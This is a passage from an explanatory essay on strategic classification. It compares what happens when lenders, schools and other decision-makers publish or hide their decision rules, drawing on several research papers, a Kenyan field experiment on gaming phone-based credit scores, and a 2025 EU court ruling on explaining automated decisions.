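Secrecy helps the lender here because applicants differ in how much they can change their features, so no published threshold can correct for the changes. Economists say that such differences muddle the information in the features. Hiding the threshold still works if some information about it leaks. If applicants believe it is a little below 0.4, those who change their features stop short of it, and the lender rightly rejects them. If they learn it exactly, the lender is back to 10%, the same as with the best published threshold. The near misses in the last section were so damaging because that lender hid a threshold that already allowed for gaming.

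### Applicants who aim badly even at a published rule

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue against the standard model's assumption that people who know a rule respond to it perfectly. If borrowers stopped exactly at a lender's cutoff, many would have credit scores at the cutoff and few would have scores just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern around 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, although lenders may also have considered other things. Marks on New York school exams did jump at the pass mark, but only because teachers raised the marks of students who had just missed it. The jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

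Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore suggest a model in which each person responds to the real rule plus their own random error. These errors occur even when the owner publishes the rule, so this isn't a model of secrecy. Their main theorem on thresholds covers every model in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the owner lowers the threshold. Of these models, the one that assumes perfect information leads the owner to choose the strictest threshold, and so gives the highest social burden, which is the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted.

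Suppose that only 40% of the lender's applicants respond to the threshold. A lender that assumes everyone responds will set the threshold at 0.6. It will then wrongly reject 60% of those rated between 0.4 and 0.6, because they don't respond, and they make up 12% of all applicants. With a threshold of 0.4 it would wrongly accept only 8%, and no creditworthy applicant would have to change anything to be accepted.

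The same paper weakens the case for hiding a rule and periodically retraining it on new data, as many companies do. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this retraining never settles if even a small share of people never respond, while the rest know the rule and respond perfectly. Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants never respond. When the threshold is 0.4, the others rated between 0.2 and 0.4 raise their ratings to exactly 0.4, so the lender's new data show a crowd of bad borrowers there. The lender raises the threshold slightly to exclude them, and the crowd moves up to the new threshold. By the time the threshold reaches about 0.495, nearly half the crowd is creditworthy, and the lender is also rejecting good borrowers who never moved. The best threshold for the latest data is then 0.4 again, and the cycle restarts.

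### Beliefs that the owner can narrow

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume that everyone starts with the same prior belief, a list of possible classifiers with a probability for each. The decision-maker can announce a shorter list, as long as it includes the real classifier. For example, a lender might say that it ignores collateral, or an employer might say that its job interviews will cover certain topics. Each person then decides what to change by weighing the chance of acceptance against the cost of the change.

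In one of their examples, secrecy helps the owner as much as it can. Test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people who would score at least 1.9 without extra effort are qualified. People are willing to raise their scores by up to one point to pass. The owner's best published cutoff is 2, and everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2. Nine in ten of them are unqualified, so the owner misclassifies 45% of people.

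Now suppose the owner hides the cutoff, and everyone thinks that it is probably 1.8 (a 90% chance) but might be 2 (10%). Someone who has reached 1.8 would have to pay 0.2 for the last step and would gain only a 10% better chance. She stops there and fails. Only people above 1.9, who are close enough for the step to cost less than 0.1, go on to 2. The owner therefore makes no mistakes, but applicants fare very differently:

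| | Cutoff of 2 published | Cutoff of 2 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 45% | 0% |
| People who raise their score | 50% | 50% |
| People who raise it and still fail | 0% | 45% |
| Average effort of those who raise it | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Secrecy helps the owner in this example for two reasons. First, a stricter published cutoff can't solve its problem, because the cutoff would have to be 2.9 and the scale stops at 2. Second, people's beliefs about the cutoff happen to be wrong in a way that benefits the owner. If they thought there was a 30% chance that the cutoff was 2, the last step would be worth taking, everyone above 1 would go to 2, and the owner would again misclassify 45% of people.

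Sometimes telling people part of the rule works better than hiding or publishing all of it. Suppose a lender's threshold is fixed at 0.5, creditworthy people still start at 0.4, and everyone is willing to raise their rating by up to 0.2. If applicants think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.64, nobody raises their rating, because an increase of 0.01 costs 5% of the loan's value and improves the chance of getting the loan by only 4.2 percentage points. If the lender announces that the threshold is between 0.46 and 0.6, the same increase within that range adds 7.1 points, and anyone who can reach 0.6 does so.

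| What the lender reveals | Who moves | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Rejects those between 0.4 and 0.5 (10%) |
| Between 0.46 and 0.6 | Those from 0.4 to 0.6, up to 0.6 | None |
| Exactly 0.5 | Those from 0.3 to 0.5, up to 0.5 | Accepts those between 0.3 and 0.4 (10%) |

Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of announcement is best for an owner whose applicants' beliefs are spread this evenly. Here it works by making creditworthy people do more than they need to. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 would have got the loan without moving. Creditworthy applicants put in four times as much total effort as they would if the lender published 0.5. A lender free to change its threshold could get the same decisions, with the same effort from applicants, by publishing 0.6.

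For other beliefs, finding the best announcement can be NP-hard. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any shared belief, hiding everything never leads to more wrong acceptances than publishing, and publishing never leads to more wrong rejections than any other choice. Both results require the rule to be a threshold at least as strict as the true standard. An owner's preference can therefore depend on which mistake costs more. If the lender in the table loses $10,000 on a bad loan and misses $500 of profit when it turns down a good one, its mistakes cost $50 per applicant when it reveals nothing and $1,000 when it publishes 0.5.

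An owner could also advise each person separately instead of telling everyone the same thing. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* attributes this approach to earlier work on recourse, in which the owner recommends an action that the person has good reason to follow. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first to apply the economics of persuasion to a classifier that isn't public.

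### Applicants who remember old rules

People sometimes know a decision-maker's past rules but not its current one. Universities, for example, publish last year's cutoff scores, and applicants plan around them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models a decision-maker that assesses applicants one at a time and improves its classifier as it goes. Applicants can't see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the next, with γ between 0 and 1.

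When the owner publishes its classifier, the best upper bound on its total number of mistakes is proportional to both a measure of how hard the family of rules is to learn and the number of different sets of features a person can reach. When the owner hides the classifier, the researchers' bound is larger by a factor of about k/(1 − γ), where k is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. They prove that no deterministic learning method can avoid either k or 1/(1 − γ) in every case.

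The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects the harm done when people keep responding to old policies they remember. Suppose a college has long rewarded applicants who retake a test, finds that this admits too many weak students, and starts rewarding harder courses instead. Good applicants have time for only one of the two. If γ is 0.9, the old policy outweighs the new one in their minds until the college has applied the new one seven times, so it wrongly rejects seven good applicants in a row. If γ is 0.99, it rejects 69. If the college had announced the change, it wouldn't have rejected any of them for this reason.

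The factor k also appears when the rule is published if people with no chance of acceptance change their features anyway, because the owner then can't tell where they started. A small error in what applicants believe can have the same effect.

Secrecy hurts the owner in this model, but this is a worst-case result that assumes some rule in the family would classify everybody correctly. It also depends on the owner changing its classifier, because an owner that had used the right rule from the start would make no mistakes, as the average of its past rules would be that same rule.

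*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that owners who choose their classifier at random do better if they let applicants see the result of the choice. The owner's mistakes per person can then approach those of the best fixed rule. Even if applicants arrive in the worst possible order for the owner, it can predict how they will respond. Hiding the choice protects the owner against a bad order of arrivals but gives it somewhat less control over how applicants respond. Random answers made copying harder in an earlier section, but the outsider there was trying to obtain something the owner wanted to keep.

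### Hiding a fairness rule

Some owners adjust their classifier to treat groups equally by some measure, and must decide whether to publish the adjustment. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that reported that publishing it can backfire. People in the better-off group exploit the adjustment, and the gap between the groups can end up wider than if the owner had made none. But Lv and colleagues prove that, in their model, an owner who hides the adjustment accepts fewer qualified people, and both groups spend more on changing their features because they aim at the wrong target.

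Lv and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible fairness rules without saying which one applies. The list might include equal acceptance rates, equal error rates or no adjustment. Applicants apply repeatedly, see the decisions and update their beliefs. Suppose an applicant thinks two rules are equally likely, and her chance of acceptance is 80% under the first and 20% under the second. If she is accepted, a full update raises her belief in the first rule to 80%, and a second acceptance raises it to 94%. They also allow for slower learners, whose belief would rise only to about 53% after the first acceptance.

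They prove that the list leads to a smaller gap between groups than full publication and to more qualified people being accepted than full secrecy. But they also prove that applicants eventually work out the real rule, and the gap should then be close to what it would be under publication. The gap also widened in their simulations. At one learning speed, the difference in acceptance rates rose from 0.181 after five rounds to 0.193 after 40, while their measure of how many qualified people got in rose from 0.553 to 0.590. The list's advantage over publication is therefore probably largest while people are still learning. All the applicants were simulated, using three public datasets and one artificial one, and few real borrowers could apply 40 times.

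### What applicants pay

An owner's accuracy can stay the same while applicants' costs change a lot. A school that openly asks for 150 books admits the same children as one that secretly asks for 100 from families who don't know that books matter, but the first school makes some families buy books. If families learn a slightly wrong version of the secret rule, they may buy 49 books and still miss out, which is worse for them than either the open rule or a well-kept secret.

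Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) find in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that publishing its algorithm benefits a firm under a broad set of conditions, and can even improve its predictions. This can happen when the hidden algorithm relies mostly on features that are only correlated with quality and that users can change very easily. The firm can use publication to push people towards features it cares about more. But users aren't always better off, because once everyone knows that a qualification counts, good candidates may have to get it just to keep up.

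The two sides' interests can therefore conflict whichever policy the owner chooses. In the test-score example, secrecy gave the owner perfect accuracy, but 45% of people worked for nothing. In the lender's case in the last section, secrecy harmed both sides. An owner that looks only at its error rate would see the harm in the lender's case but not in the test-score example.

### A field experiment in Kenya

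Most of this work makes assumptions about how people will respond, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the responses of 1,557 people in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much like the apps that lenders there use to decide on small loans. The app offered people money if their phone use made them look like a particular type of person. One message promised up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that the user had a high income.

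The researchers first paid participants to change individual habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. The researchers then trained a *strategy-robust* rule that gave less weight to habits that people could easily change, and compared it with standard rules.

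They also varied how much they told people about the rule. Telling people the details reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for standard rules and by about 8% for the strategy-robust rule. Secrecy therefore protected the standard rules in this experiment, which supports the traditional argument for it, but designing the rule to account for gaming removed about two-thirds of the benefit of secrecy.

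According to Jagadeesan and colleagues' summary of the experiment, participants who saw the rule's weights tended to change their habits in the right direction, though their responses varied a lot. Those who didn't see the weights often changed in the wrong direction, as the simulated borrowers in the last section did when they had few examples to learn from.

The experiment compares people who were told the rule with people who weren't, so it is weaker evidence about a secret rule that people learn from years of decisions. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation had become common in digital lending as borrowers learned what raises their limits. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, raising their borrowing limit was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. The 8% loss in the owner's predictive performance also comes from one setting with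 small rewards, and a lender with more at stake might see more gaming.

### The duty to explain

European Union law limits how much the owner can hide. The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic" behind them. Companies that sell credit scores have often argued that the logic is a trade secret.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this conflict on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate. The agency declined to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrecy.

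The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula doesn't meet this duty, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests case by case. A country can't pass a law that always puts trade secrets first.

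The ruling doesn't oblige owners to publish their classifiers, but it does require them to tell people something. The explanation the court suggested is close to a counterfactual, so it can reveal a simple model. An owner might therefore prefer to show the effect of changing one feature at a time, which reveals less, though an authority might not find a vague version meaningful.

An exact explanation means applicants don't have to guess what to change. But they get it only after a rejection, and it helps only if the decision-maker still uses the same rule when they reapply.
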